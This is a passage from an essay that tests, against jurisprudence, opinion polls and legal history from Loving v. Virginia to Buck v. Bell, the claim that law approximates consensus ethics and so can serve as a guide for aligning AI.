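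In practice, Radbruch's formula only rules out monstrous laws. Nearly all the laws that a democratic legislature passes meet it easily, including many that most people dislike, so whether a statute passes the test tells us very little about whether the public agrees with it.

### Finnis on defective law

Flanagan and Hannikainen trace the slogan "an unjust law is no law at all" to Augustine. Taken literally, it is hard to believe, because people go to prison under unjust laws. The Australian philosopher John Finnis defended a more plausible version in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He argued that an unjust law is a defective case of law, much as an invalid argument is still an argument and a quack medicine is still in some sense a medicine. An explanation of what arguments are would begin with good ones, since bad ones are attempts at the same thing.

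Finnis thinks that law exists to serve the common good, meaning the conditions that let a community's members flourish. He says people flourish by taking part in basic goods, including life, knowledge, friendship and play. He argues that a theorist who ignores this purpose can list the features of legal systems but can't explain why those features matter, or why lawyers consider some systems better examples of law than others.

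Finnis agrees with Hart about which statutes are valid, and he accepts that people can identify human law and its content without a moral argument. A database of valid statutes would therefore be the same under either theory. They disagree about how to explain law, and about whether the explanation should start with law that serves its purpose.

Finnis's theory relies on what Hart called critical morality. He argues from what he takes to be objectively good for people, and he doesn't change his conclusions when public opinion changes. For example, he has defended the view that homosexual acts are wrong, which only 5 percent of Germans told Pew they believed. If Finnis is right about ethics, then German law on the subject and the consensus it matches are both defective, judged by what he thinks law is for.

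### Dworkin on reading law in its best light

Ronald Dworkin's criticism is more awkward for positivists, because it starts from what judges do in ordinary cases. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. New York's statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the state's highest court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that no one should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that the judges treated this principle as law, though no legislature had enacted it, and that they accepted it partly because it was fair.

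Dworkin turned this into a general theory in *Law's Empire* (1986). A judge first collects the relevant statutes and past decisions, then looks for sets of principles that could explain most of them. If more than one set fits well enough, she chooses the one that puts the law in its best moral light and uses it to decide the new case. In his view, the law requires whatever follows from the best interpretation, so a moral judgment helps determine what the law already is.

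He illustrated the method with an English case, *McLoughlin v. O'Brian* (1982). A careless driver had injured a woman's husband and children while she was at home. About two hours later, she saw her family at the hospital, learned that one daughter was dead, and suffered severe shock. Earlier courts had mostly compensated people who saw an accident or reached the scene soon after. A judge could read these decisions as limiting compensation to people at the scene, or as compensating anyone whose shock the driver should have foreseen. Both readings fit the decisions reasonably well, so Dworkin's judge has to ask which principle is better. It is hard to see why a mother should receive nothing because she first saw her injured children in a hospital corridor, and the House of Lords allowed the claim.

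Hart replied that the principle in *Riggs* was already an established maxim of the courts, so it had a source. In a postscript published after his death, he accepted that a rule of recognition could include moral principles. He thought that where the sources don't settle a case, judges have discretion and make new law. On that view, the Lords created a right for Mrs. McLoughlin, while on Dworkin's view they discovered one she already had. Caputo (2026), who compares judges with AI models in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, reads the debate between positivists and interpretivists such as Dworkin as essentially about whose values should guide such decisions.

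Dworkin's method resembles Johnston's advice to favor the core values of the law over a detailed rule that conflicts with them, but it doesn't support the equivalence claim, because Dworkin's best moral light isn't popular opinion. When he wrote about the morality of a community, he meant the principles that its laws and institutions presuppose, which its members may not recognize or like. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he wrote that an ideal judge should defend those principles "against any inconsistent opinion however popular".

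Suppose a country's constitution guarantees equal treatment, and 80 percent of its people want to exclude a religious minority from public office. A judge following Dworkin would ask what principle best justifies the guarantee, and she would very likely strike down the exclusion. The law would then fail to approximate what most people in that country think, whether she is right and it is better than the consensus or she is wrong and it contains her mistake.

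The guarantee does limit her to moral theories that fit the statutes and decisions other people in the community made, so she can't simply apply her favorite. Where those statutes and decisions largely express shared judgments, her interpretation will too. But that overlap comes from how the statutes were made, and her moral reasoning may move the law closer to the consensus or further from it.

### Experiments on the ordinary concept of law

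Philosophers on both sides often say that their view matches what people ordinarily mean by "law". Raz, for example, objected that natural law theory fails to explain "our ordinary concept of law". According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, theorists usually assumed positivism to be the more intuitive view but rarely said why. Until recently, hardly anyone had asked non-philosophers what they mean by "law".

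Flanagan and Hannikainen did so in three studies. They described a fictional country called Figuria, whose constitution gives an elected assembly unlimited power to legislate and doesn't mention individual rights. The assembly follows every formality in banning interracial marriage. In the first study, 218 students at Maynooth University in Ireland rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Average agreement was 4.16 that there was a sense in which the ban was law, and 4.50 that it was ultimately "not truly a law".

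The second study added other wicked statutes, such as compulsory sterilization of people with below-average IQs, and some harmless ones, such as a ban on flammable nightclothes for children. The third asked 300 people, half on the political left and half on the right, about divisive subjects such as assisted suicide and drug use. Flanagan and Hannikainen then sorted the answers by the concept of law each one implied.

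| How participants treated the statute | Grossly unjust statutes | Divisive statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Law, without qualification | 26% | 57% |
| Law in one sense, but not truly law | 30% | 23% |
| Not law in any sense | 35% | 12% |
| No interpretable pattern | 10% | 8% |

Most people in the first two studies did not treat a grossly unjust statute as law in the full sense, although Figuria's legislature had passed it correctly. This is a problem for positivists who rely on ordinary usage. In the third study, most people accepted divisive statutes as law, which suggests that the effect occurs only when the injustice is serious. This result seems closer to Radbruch's threshold than to the slogan that every unjust law is no law.

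The answers about harmless statutes, however, are a reason for caution. Average agreement that such a statute was "not truly a law" was 3.74, so participants barely leaned toward accepting it as truly law. If people hesitate to call a rule about children's nightclothes truly law, the wording of the question may also cause some of their hesitation about the wicked statutes.

In a larger follow-up, *Lawful, but Not Really*, Flanagan and de Almeida (2024) asked 390 people whether certain conduct, such as a man's sexual violence against his wife, was lawful in Figuria. In some versions, the legislature had just lifted a ban on the conduct, and in others it had never imposed one. Participants could answer that the conduct was lawful, unlawful, or clearly lawful in a sense but ultimately not lawful at all.

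They called morally neutral conduct simply lawful 84 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for wicked conduct. The share who chose the mixed answer rose from 10 percent for neutral conduct to 36 percent for wicked conduct. Whether a ban had ever existed made no significant difference. For some people, then, an act can be illegal in a deep sense even if no legislature has ever prohibited it, a view that the Roman statesman Cicero held but few modern natural lawyers would defend.

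Still, 41 percent of those who judged wicked conduct called it lawful in every case they read. Another 23 percent always gave the mixed answer, and 32 percent varied between cases. Flanagan and de Almeida say they can't tell from their data whether different people have different concepts of law or whether everyone shares one concept that supports conflicting answers.

Participants may also have been thinking of their own countries, where a constitution would forbid such laws. The researchers tried to prevent this by naming Figuria in each answer. They also checked whether people were using "not lawful" to mean "wrong", by letting half of them state separately that the conduct was immoral. This made no significant difference to their answers about legality.

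Tests of Fuller's requirements gave less stable results. Donelson and Hannikainen asked 242 American adults and 73 members of state bar associations whether laws observe the eight principles, and whether laws have to. When different groups of the public answered the two questions, average support was 50 percent for saying that actual laws observe the principles and 58 percent for saying that the laws of an unfamiliar society would have to. This is odd, because if laws must have a feature, then actual laws do have it. When one group answered both questions, the order reversed, with 58 percent for actual laws and 48 percent for necessity. The lawyers each answered only one question, and their support was also higher for necessity, at 67 percent, than for actual laws, at 47 percent.

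Support also varied by principle. Seventy percent agreed that laws are or must be public, but only 29 percent said the same about consistency. Support was much lower when people considered specific violations. Participants endorsed Fuller's principles 67 percent of the time when asked in the abstract. Either before or after those questions, they also read about rules that broke the principles, such as two statutes for the same highway, one forbidding speeds above 80 kilometers per hour and the other forbidding speeds below 85, so that every driver gets a ticket. Only 21 percent of their answers denied that such rules were truly laws.

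Flanagan and de Almeida ran a similar test with 299 people and offered the mixed answer as a third option. For statutes that were contradictory, unintelligible or not enforced as written, only 26 percent of answers were simply "a law," while 38 percent were mixed and 36 percent denied that the statute was law. The samples and examples differed, but much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the answers offered. Participants called even statutes without these defects, including ordinary speed limits, simply "a law" just 54 percent of the time, which Flanagan and de Almeida found surprising. They also acknowledge a recent criticism that people will apply two-sense language to almost any concept if a question encourages them to.

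These experiments therefore give fairly good evidence that many people are reluctant to call a monstrous statute law without qualification, but poor evidence about exactly what people think law is. They also don't refute positivism, because ordinary people can be wrong about the nature of law, as they can about the nature of heat. Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson found that people guess what the law is from what they think it ought to be, which suggests one way they could be mistaken about its nature.

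Even if ordinary usage settled the matter, it wouldn't help the equivalence claim much. The more strongly participants disapproved of conduct, the less likely they were to call it lawful. In Flanagan and de Almeida's scenario about violence against wives, the legislature acted because of "widespread sexist attitudes", so the law appears to have matched what many Figurians believed. Participants who denied that the violence was truly lawful were judging Figuria's law by their own morality rather than Figuria's.

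## Where law and shared morality come apart

Both sides of that debate about the nature of law accept that legislatures sometimes forbid what people approve of and permit what people condemn. These mismatches have several causes, and Johnston answers some better than others.

### Lying and failing to rescue

Hardly any legal system forbids lying as such. Legislatures punish only particular lies, such as fraud and perjury. The US Congress went further in 2006 by making it a crime to falsely claim a military medal. The next year Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board who had never served, told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. A federal appeals court reversed his conviction on free speech grounds, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2012, even though, according to the leading opinion, almost everyone would find his statements contemptible. In 2013 Congress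 passed a narrower statute, close to ordinary fraud law, that covers only people who lie about medals to get money or some other tangible benefit.

Leaving someone to die is much worse than lying about a medal, but it is often legal too. In 1928 the highest court of Massachusetts considered a lawsuit against a man who had rented a canoe to a very drunk customer. According to the lawsuit, the canoe overturned, and the customer clung to it for about half an hour, shouting for help, while the owner heard him and did nothing. The customer drowned. The court held that the owner had no duty to refuse the rental or to attempt a rescue.

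Most common-law jurisdictions still have no general duty to rescue. Groninger's *No Duty to Rescue* lists five exceptions in American law. A person may have to help if he injured the victim carelessly, injured the victim innocently, has a special relationship with the victim, has already taken on the rescue, or is covered by a statute that requires it. Vermont has such a statute, with a maximum fine of $100. Australia's Northern Territory imposes a general duty (Sydney Criminal Lawyers, *Is It a Crime Not to Help Someone in Danger?*). Ireland has no such duty, and its Law Reform Commission advised against introducing one (TheJournal.ie, 2014).

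Most European countries outside the common law make it a crime not to help a person in need, according to Borysiak's *Tort Liability for a Failure to Render Assistance in a Comparative Perspective* (2024). The maximum penalty is a year in prison in Germany and five years in France. German law requires help only when it is necessary and can reasonably be expected of the bystander. Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* describes a case in which a local court fined several people between 2,400 and 3,600 euros for walking past an elderly man who lay collapsed in the lobby of a bank in Essen.

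German and American law differ on whether a bystander may ignore a dying man, but Germans and Americans probably don't differ as much about the morality of doing so. Many of Robinson and Darley's American participants would have punished a bystander who let a stranger drown, though lightly. If people in both countries make roughly the same moral judgment, German and American law can't both match it.

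The history of these laws is also awkward for Johnston, because two dictatorships put a widely shared moral duty into law and most American legislatures never have. The Nazi government introduced the German offense in 1935, in the same amendment that let judges punish people according to "healthy popular feeling", and the Vichy regime introduced the French one in 1941. Both countries did keep the duty when they became democracies again, and Belgium adopted one in 1961.

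### Why legislators leave wrongs unpunished

A legislature that agreed with the public on every moral question would still leave many wrongs legal. To catch people who lie to their spouses, the police would need informers or microphones in private homes, and most people would consider that worse than the lies. Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, gave a similar explanation for why adultery is legal. He thought adultery that broke up a marriage did as much harm as bigamy, but that a law against adultery would be too hard to enforce because people generally see it as a human weakness that doesn't deserve prison.

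Immanuel Kant argued that some moral duties can't be enforced, regardless of cost. *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) distinguishes duties of right, which others may force a person to perform, from duties of virtue, which require a person to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others. A court can make a debtor pay, and he has then done his duty even if he resents it. But force can't make anyone adopt an end. The state can tax a miser to feed the poor, but this doesn't make him generous. Kant also thought that people have some latitude in whom they help and how much, so a judge would often struggle to tell whether someone had failed in a duty of virtue.

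Kant's division explains the law on lying quite well. He thought every lie violated a duty to oneself, but as a matter of right he objected only to lies that directly wrong someone else, such as falsely claiming that they agreed to a contract. Congress drew a similar line when it rewrote the law on lying about medals. The division does not explain the law on rescue as well. Kant treated helping people in need as a duty of virtue, but throwing a rope to a drowning man can save him whatever the motive, and German courts evidently can tell when someone has failed to help. Even John Stuart Mill, the philosopher most often cited for the view that law should only prevent harm to others, thought the state could compel people to save a life.

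Johnston's best reply is that law is a moral minimum. The German jurist Georg Jellinek described it that way in 1878, and Devlin agreed. Devlin quoted African elders who told a man in a family dispute that they could make him divide the crops, but added, "we have not power to make you behave like an upright man".

The view that law sets a moral minimum is a fair description of much criminal law, but a minimum is only part of morality, so accepting this view means giving up the claim that law and shared morality are "essentially equivalent". In *Learning societal values from law*, a LessWrong discussion of a similar proposal, a critic calls law "a partial expression" of human values. A defender answers that law is imperfect, but that there is no better synthesized source. Both could be right, but someone who starts from the minimum still has to learn from another source what to add to it.

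### Devlin and Hart on enforcing shared morality

Devlin's lecture responded to the 1957 Wolfenden Report, in which a British government committee recommended legalizing homosexual acts between consenting men in private. The committee said there must be a realm of private morality that is "not the law's business".

Devlin denied that anyone could mark out in advance a realm of private morality that the law must leave alone. He argued that a society is a community of ideas, including ideas about how its members should live, and that it will disintegrate if they stop sharing those ideas. It may therefore use law to protect its morality, just as it uses the law of treason to protect its government. He thought English law already did this. A murderer can't defend himself by showing that his victim agreed to die, which is hard to explain if the law exists only to protect individuals from one another.

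But Devlin wanted lawmakers to use this power sparingly. He thought they should allow as much freedom as the integrity of society permits, respect privacy where possible, and be slow to act on new moral questions, since public tolerance changes and laws are hard to withdraw.

He also required more than a majority for a moral view to count as shared. His test was what any twelve people drawn at random for a jury might be expected to agree on unanimously after discussion. If 90 percent of the public condemns an act, as Americans do with affairs, the chance that twelve random people all condemn it before discussion is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. At 95 percent, the chance is about 54 percent. Discussion might win over a dissenter or two, but much of what Johnston would call consensus might fail this test.

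Hart found Devlin's argument unclear and criticized several readings of it, which Bassham (2012) sets out in *Legislating Morality*. If Devlin meant that societies tend to collapse when they stop enforcing their morality, he needed evidence and gave almost none. Hart pointed to European countries that had legalized homosexual acts long before and had not collapsed. If Devlin meant that a society simply is its shared morality, then any moral change replaces one society with another by definition, which is no reason to prevent the change. In 1967 Hart identified another possible argument, that a majority may preserve a moral environment it values. Bassham says Hart never directly answered it, though later liberals replied that individual rights sometimes require a society to accept the risk of unwelcome change.

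Devlin answered that any breach of morality might threaten society, not that every breach would, so lawmakers couldn't exempt a whole area of conduct from the law. Bassham accepts that this position is coherent, but objects that someone must show that the conduct is dangerous before punishing it, and Devlin never did. Bassham adds that European countries have since become less religious and repealed many of their laws on morals without anything like the collapse Devlin feared.

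Devlin did better when he pressed Hart on the consent of victims. Hart said the law could reject consent as a defense because it may protect people from themselves. Devlin asked why it should then protect them only from physical harm and not from moral harm. Bassham thinks Hart needed to say more about this, but he scores the whole debate two and a half to one in Hart's favor. *Patrick Devlin’s The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, however, reports that well over half of the contributors to a 2013 journal issue on the debate thought Devlin had the stronger argument.

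The equivalence claim faces a problem whether Devlin or Hart was right, because neither wanted the law to enforce all of shared morality. Devlin would leave some wrongs unpunished for practical reasons, and Hart would leave more unpunished on principle. Parliament adopted the committee's proposal for England and Wales in 1967, less than a decade after Devlin had described a "general abhorrence" of homosexuality. As more legislators accept Hart's view, more acts will be both widely condemned and legal, and this need not involve a failure of democracy.

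### A right to do wrong

Waldron went further than Hart in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981), arguing that people can have a moral right to do things that are morally wrong. His examples include a lottery winner who spends all the money on racehorses and champagne and refuses to give any to a desperately deserving charity, and someone who campaigns for a racist party. They have a right to do these things in the sense that other people shouldn't stop them, but anyone may tell them that they are acting wrongly.

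Waldron argues that rights protect the choices that shape a person's life, and people can make any such choice badly. If rights covered only acts that are good or morally indifferent, they would protect little besides trivial decisions, such as what to have for breakfast. A skeptic could say that only the general freedom to choose is valuable, and that its wrongful uses are a drawback of having it. That changes the justification, but the law would probably be the same.

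This helps Johnston in one respect. If most people think affairs are wrong but also think the state has no right to punish them, a legislature that leaves affairs legal is following a shared moral judgment. But someone who consults the law to learn what people consider wrong will be misled, because adultery is then as legal as acts that nobody considers wrong.

### Acts that are wrong only because they are illegal

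Law forbids many innocent acts, so it is not just a moral minimum, which would permit some wrongs but forbid nothing innocent. Lawyers call such an act *malum prohibitum*, wrong because prohibited, as opposed to *malum in se*, wrong in itself. Devlin put speeding and blocking the highway in the first category.

Johnston could reply that these acts become wrong once the rule exists. Nobody in Britain would have a moral reason to drive on the left without a custom or rule, but now that there is one, driving on the right could kill someone. The rule makes a vague duty not to endanger others specific enough to follow. This is a good reply, but in Johnston's argument the consensus comes before the law. British drivers condemn driving on the right because of the rule, so their agreement with it isn't evidence that lawmakers registered an earlier consensus.

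The reply is less convincing for rules that don't coordinate anything. In 2003 a US federal appeals court upheld sentences of just over eight years for three men in the lobster trade. They had shipped lobsters from Honduras in plastic bags instead of the boxes Honduran rules required, and some of the lobsters were too small. The convictions included smuggling and money laundering, but the case depended on breaches of Honduran rules. Many people may object to catching young lobsters because it depletes the stock, but a moral consensus about the bags is hard to imagine.

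Other rules stay on the books after losing support, because repealing them takes work and can fail. Alabama's constitution still required separate schools for white and Black children in 2004, though courts had long since made this unenforceable. State leaders asked voters to delete the language and expected little resistance, but the proposal narrowly failed. Hoff (2004), in *Taxes Cloud Vote in Ala. Over Race*, attributes the defeat to fear of tax increases. Opponents had warned that another part of the amendment could let judges order the state to spend more on schools. Voters rejected two such proposals before approving one in 2020 (The Cullman Times, *Alabama approves bid to cut racist phrases from Constitution*, 2020), with 67 percent of the vote (Fox 4, *Alabama approves bid to cut racist phrases from constitution*, 2020).

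A defender can say that legal systems correct outdated rules in practice long before anyone amends them. Police ignore them, and juries, as Devlin observed, sometimes take a merciful view of the facts when they think a law is too strict. The law in practice therefore matches public opinion better than the statute book does, but someone who reads only the statute book can't tell which prohibitions still have support.

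### Interracial marriage

U.S. law on interracial marriage shows how complicated a lag between law and opinion can be. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) tracks the share of Americans who approve of marriages between Black and white people, and its *Americans Slow to Back Interracial Marriage* (2017) gives the figure for 1978.

| Year | Americans who approve | State of the law |
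|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | Many states, including Virginia, ban such marriages |
| 1968 | 20% | No ban is enforceable, after a 1967 Supreme Court ruling |
| 1978 | 36% | No ban is enforceable |
| 1997 | 64% | No ban is enforceable, but Alabama's constitution still contains one |
| 2021 | 94% | Alabama has repealed its ban |

In June 1958 Richard Loving, a white man, and Mildred Jeter, a Black woman, married in Washington, D.C., then went home to Virginia, where their marriage was a felony. They pleaded guilty, and a judge suspended their one-year sentences on condition that they leave the state and not return together for 25 years. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed their convictions because Virginia's ban on interracial marriage violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. At the time, 16 states still had such bans, and 14 others had repealed theirs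 in the previous 15 years.

Very few Americans approved of interracial marriage at the time of those repeals, but disapproving of a marriage is different from wanting to make it a crime. In 1963, 38 percent of white Americans opposed laws against intermarriage, according to HumanProgress' *Declining Racist Attitudes*, while only 17 percent approved of such marriages five years later. A January 1965 Gallup poll of the whole public found 48 percent in favor of the laws and 46 percent against. Support was 72 percent among southern whites, 42 percent among whites elsewhere, and nearly 30 percent among southern Blacks.

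*Loving v. Virginia* moved the law of 16 states further from most Americans' moral judgment. Approval of interracial marriage didn't reach a majority until the 1990s, about thirty years after the ruling.

*Loving* corrected an injustice, but it was a step backward if law is judged only by how well it matches consensus ethics. Johnston would presumably call the ruling an example of law correcting itself. He could answer that Americans already shared a belief in equality and that the bans on interracial marriage contradicted it. But that agreement was abstract, and in 1967 most Americans evidently didn't apply it to marriage. To praise the ruling, he has to say that they were wrong, which is a judgment of critical morality.

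In Alabama, the text of the law then fell behind public opinion. The state constitution said that the legislature could never authorize marriage between "any white person and a negro". Pew Charitable Trusts' *Alabama Voters to Decide Fate of Miscegenation Ban* (2000) explains that politicians had mostly been happy to leave the provision alone, since it had no legal force and gave them no urgent reason to take a stand. In a poll before the November 2000 repeal vote, nearly two-thirds of respondents wanted to remove it, although only 31 percent of white respondents approved of interracial marriage.

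Alabama voters repealed the state's ban on interracial marriage in 2000 with 59.49 percent of the vote, but 545,933 people voted against repeal, according to Ballotpedia's *Alabama Interracial Marriage, Amendment 2 (2000)*. In a similar vote in South Carolina two years earlier, 38 percent wanted to keep that state's ban (Richter 2017, *Alabama Anti-Miscegenation Statute*). In 1999, the ban in Alabama's constitution did not reflect what most voters wanted the law to be, but it fairly accurately reflected what many white residents thought of interracial marriage.

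### Compulsory sterilization

On the same day in March 1924, Virginia adopted the marriage law it later used against the Lovings and a law for sterilizing people in state institutions whom officials considered hereditarily unfit. Indiana had passed the first sterilization law in 1907, and more than 30 states followed.

Virginia chose Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, as the test case for its sterilization law. Officials claimed that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all "feeble-minded". In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Historians later found that Buck's lawyer had close ties to the institution that wanted to sterilize her, and that her daughter had done well at school. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under such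 laws.

Forced sterilization laws seem to have been popular. In a poll *Fortune* published in 1937, about two-thirds of respondents supported sterilizing "mental defectives". The future consensus in favor of forced sterilization that JWJohnston imagined was close to American opinion in the 1930s.

If the poll is right, the equivalence claim holds in this case, and the law was terrible. A judge could have refused to apply the statute under something like Radbruch's formula, but only by relying on a standard other than majority opinion.

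Johnston concedes that the practice of law "has often been flawed", and he expects legal systems to improve as values change. In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilizing repeat offenders because it covered thieves but exempted embezzlers, but the Court left *Buck v. Bell* in place. Virginia repealed its sterilization statute in 1974, 50 years after passing it, and the repeal couldn't reverse the operations already performed. A legal system that follows consensus can correct this kind of error only after the consensus has changed, and people can continue to be harmed until then.

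### People and animals without a vote

An unjust consensus is different from a consensus that leaves people out, although the same law can involve both. Suppose 100 people can vote, and 70 of them support a rule. If 40 others live under the rule without a vote and all oppose it, support among everyone it binds is 70 out of 140, or 50 percent, which is not a consensus. If only two people lack a vote, support is still 70 out of 102, or about 69 percent, and giving them a vote wouldn't protect them from the majority. Voting rights probably wouldn't have protected the people whom American states sterilized either, since they were a tiny share of the population.

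Alabama's 1901 constitution excluded people from voting on a large scale. White male delegates wrote it to secure white supremacy, as the Equal Justice Initiative's *Alabama Voters Pass Amendment 4 to Address Constitution's Legacy of Racial Injustice* (2020) recounts. The state had about 181,000 Black men of voting age in 1900, but fewer than 3,000 were registered by 1903. The laws that followed may have matched the opinions of voters, but that is weak evidence of the moral judgments of Alabamians as a whole.

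Johnston can point out that democracies have corrected much of this. American women won the vote nationally in 1920, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 removed most of the barriers that southern states had built against Black voters. These changes are evidence of self-correction, but they came slowly, and some exclusions remain. The Sentencing Project, an American research group, estimated that about four million citizens couldn't vote in 2024 because of a felony conviction.

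Giving more people in a country the vote doesn't help foreigners, who have no vote on that country's tariffs, arms sales or carbon emissions. Nay opens *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* with the aim of aligning AI with "the billions of people impacted", but no legislature answers to all of them. Foreigners' interests do get some weight, because governments can negotiate treaties on their citizens' behalf and many citizens of rich countries care about people abroad, but people who don't bear the consequences largely decide how much.

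Future people can't vote under any reform. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016 to speak for them, but the commissioner can only advise and review public bodies, not block their decisions. Animals have interests but presumably make no moral judgments that a consensus could include, so the law protects them only as far as people care about them. In 1959, Devlin thought hardly anyone could contemplate deliberate cruelty to animals without disgust. Yet many American states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws, so an industry can make a painful practice legal by adopting it widely.

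Johnston's own standard for law is the agreement of a significant majority of "those affected", whether or not they can vote. No legislature could meet it for a law on nuclear waste, because most of the people affected haven't been born.

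## Why law can have authority where people disagree

Several political philosophers think law can have authority even on the subjects that legislatures argue about most, where it seldom matches a moral consensus. Their arguments concern legitimacy, a lawmaking body's right to settle a matter for others, which it can have even when it settles the matter wrongly. If they are right, law can deserve deference without matching a consensus, and so could be a good substitute for one.

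### Waldron's argument from disagreement

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) argues that judges shouldn't overrule legislatures on questions of rights. His argument also gives people a reason to accept statutes they oppose.

The argument starts from the need for common rules. People can disagree forever about the meaning of *Hamlet*, but a country has to decide whether to hang murderers. Yet people do disagree about such questions, mostly in good faith. Even in a society that takes rights seriously and has adopted a bill of rights, Waldron expects disputes about abortion, hate speech and the treatment of criminal suspects. *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* (Latham-Gambi, 2020) explains that he uses the phrase "circumstances of politics" for situations where people feel a need to act together but disagree about what to do.

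When people disagree about justice, they need a procedure that both sides can accept as fair whoever wins. They can't settle the dispute by adopting the correct view of justice, because they disagree about which view is correct. A rule that statutes stand unless they violate rights would only restart the argument, because people also disagree about what violates rights.

Waldron then imagines a citizen on the losing side who asks why a few hundred legislators should decide for her, and why they didn't give more weight to the members who agreed with her. The legislators should decide because she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing them. They didn't give the members on her side more weight because majority decision gives each opinion as much weight as it can have without giving another opinion less. She can still think the law is wrong and campaign against it, but if she ignores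 it, she puts her own judgment above that of people with an equal claim to decide.

Waldron cites a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952. For a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats the options alike, lets one extra supporter break a tie in an option's favor, and never lets extra support hurt an option. A rule that requires 70 percent support for any change doesn't treat the options alike, because it favors existing law. This is awkward for Johnston, who wants law to reflect a "significant majority". If 69 percent of people wanted to repeal a law and failed, they could reasonably object that their opinions counted for less.

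The political theorist Charles Beitz objected that equal respect also depends on what a decision does to people, so a majority that counts a minority's votes and then takes its property doesn't show it much respect. *Democracy and Disagreement* (Eisgruber 2002) quotes Waldron's reply that people disagree about which outcomes are respectful, so a society can't use that standard to settle its disagreements. Waldron suspects that majority decision is the only procedure consistent with equal respect, but doubts anyone can prove it.

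Waldron does accept some limits on voting. Ronald Dworkin persuaded him that people in an overcrowded lifeboat shouldn't vote on whom to throw overboard. Waldron still thinks they could fairly vote on a rule, such as drawing straws or making the oldest person leave. But everyone in the boat can see who the oldest person is, so a vote for that rule is hard to distinguish from a vote to throw that person overboard.

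### Law without a consensus behind it

Waldron cites the British Parliament's debate on capital punishment in the 1960s as an example of responsible lawmaking. Parliament suspended hanging for murder in 1965 and made the change permanent in 1969, although polls showed that most Britons wanted to keep hanging. If Waldron is right, supporters of hanging still had to accept the law, even though it did not reflect what most Britons thought.

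Waldron's argument therefore supports deference to law but counts against the equivalence claim. Johnston thinks people should follow the law because it records judgments they already share, whereas Waldron thinks they should follow it because they need a common rule even where they disagree.

The hanging vote also raises a question about Waldron's claim that elections and votes in the legislature together roughly approximate a majority vote of all citizens. If he means that they produce the same results as such a vote, he faces the same contrary evidence as Johnston, including Lax and Phillips's findings on state policy. He more plausibly means that they give citizens a roughly equal say. That claim is consistent with many unpopular laws, but proof that a rich minority has far more influence than everyone else would refute it.

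Agreeing to follow the law doesn't end disagreement either. Latham-Gambi uses *Riggs v. Palmer*, in which a murderer sought to inherit from his victim, to show that agreeing to follow the law can even create disagreement. The judges agreed that justice was against the murderer but disagreed about what the statute required. Latham-Gambi concludes that people respect the law to express a commitment to their political community, and that the law's ability to settle disputes is less fundamental.

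### Why not toss a coin?

Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, objects that fairness alone can't explain why majority decisions have authority. A coin toss also treats everyone equally, but few people would want to settle abortion law with one.

Waldron had anticipated this. He replied that majority rule gives each person the highest equal chance of deciding the outcome. Suppose there are *n* voters, where *n* is odd, and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. One person's vote decides the result if the others are tied, which has a probability of

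C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

If officials instead drew one ballot at random, each person's chance of deciding the result would be 1/n.

| Number of voters | Chance of deciding a majority vote | Chance of deciding by random ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 33% |
| 11 | 25% | 9% |
| 101 | 8% | 1% |

Estlund accepts that majority rule gives everyone the highest equal chance of casting the deciding vote, but he doesn't see why fairness requires the highest equal chance rather than just an equal one. A coin toss also gives everyone an equal chance of deciding the outcome, though that chance is zero. He also points out that Waldron's standard favors tiny legislatures. A member of a three-person chamber has a 50 percent chance of casting the deciding vote, but Waldron prefers large, diverse assemblies that debate before they vote.

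The obvious reason to prefer such assemblies is that they are more likely to make good decisions. Estlund argues that a democratic procedure needs some tendency to be right, and that people can have grounds to believe in this tendency before they agree on what justice is. Scientists similarly trust experimental methods before they know the correct results. Condorcet's jury theorem would provide such grounds if voters were more likely than chance to be right and sufficiently independent. Waldron answers that people disagree about how to acquire moral knowledge as much as they disagree about justice.

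Estlund objects to this answer because people disagree about majority rule as well. If authority needs a basis that nobody can reasonably reject, and people can reasonably reject every basis, then no government has authority. In a later article, Waldron replies that people have to choose some procedure, so they have to consider what makes one fair even if they disagree about that too. This explains why a society needs a procedure, but not why someone who reasonably rejects majority rule has a duty to accept its results.

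Estlund's view would help Johnston a little, since it would make law some evidence of what is right, though not of what people think, because the procedure is supposed to track justice.

### Christiano on public equality

The philosopher Thomas Christiano also starts from equality, but according to the University of Arizona's summary of his 2008 book, *The Constitution of Equality*, he requires laws to treat people as equals in ways they can see. People are fallible judges of one another's interests and tend to favor their own. A benevolent ruler might sincerely weigh everyone's interests equally, but his subjects would have to take his word for it, whereas people can see for themselves whether they have equal votes.

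This gives Christiano an answer to the coin toss, which gives nobody a say. In his *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he argues that the same principle grounds both democracy and liberal rights, so it explains why a democratic assembly has authority and also limits what a majority may do. Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, lists freedom of conscience, private pursuits and association among the rights that Christiano derives from the principle. A majority that banned a minority's religion would publicly treat that minority as inferior, and the fact that the minority had voted would not justify the ban.

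Waldron could object that people disagree about what public equality requires. Some think a ban on racist speech protects it, and others think the ban violates it. Christiano's limit is most useful against gross violations, such as taking away a group's right to vote, and less useful in disputes like this.

### Raz's test

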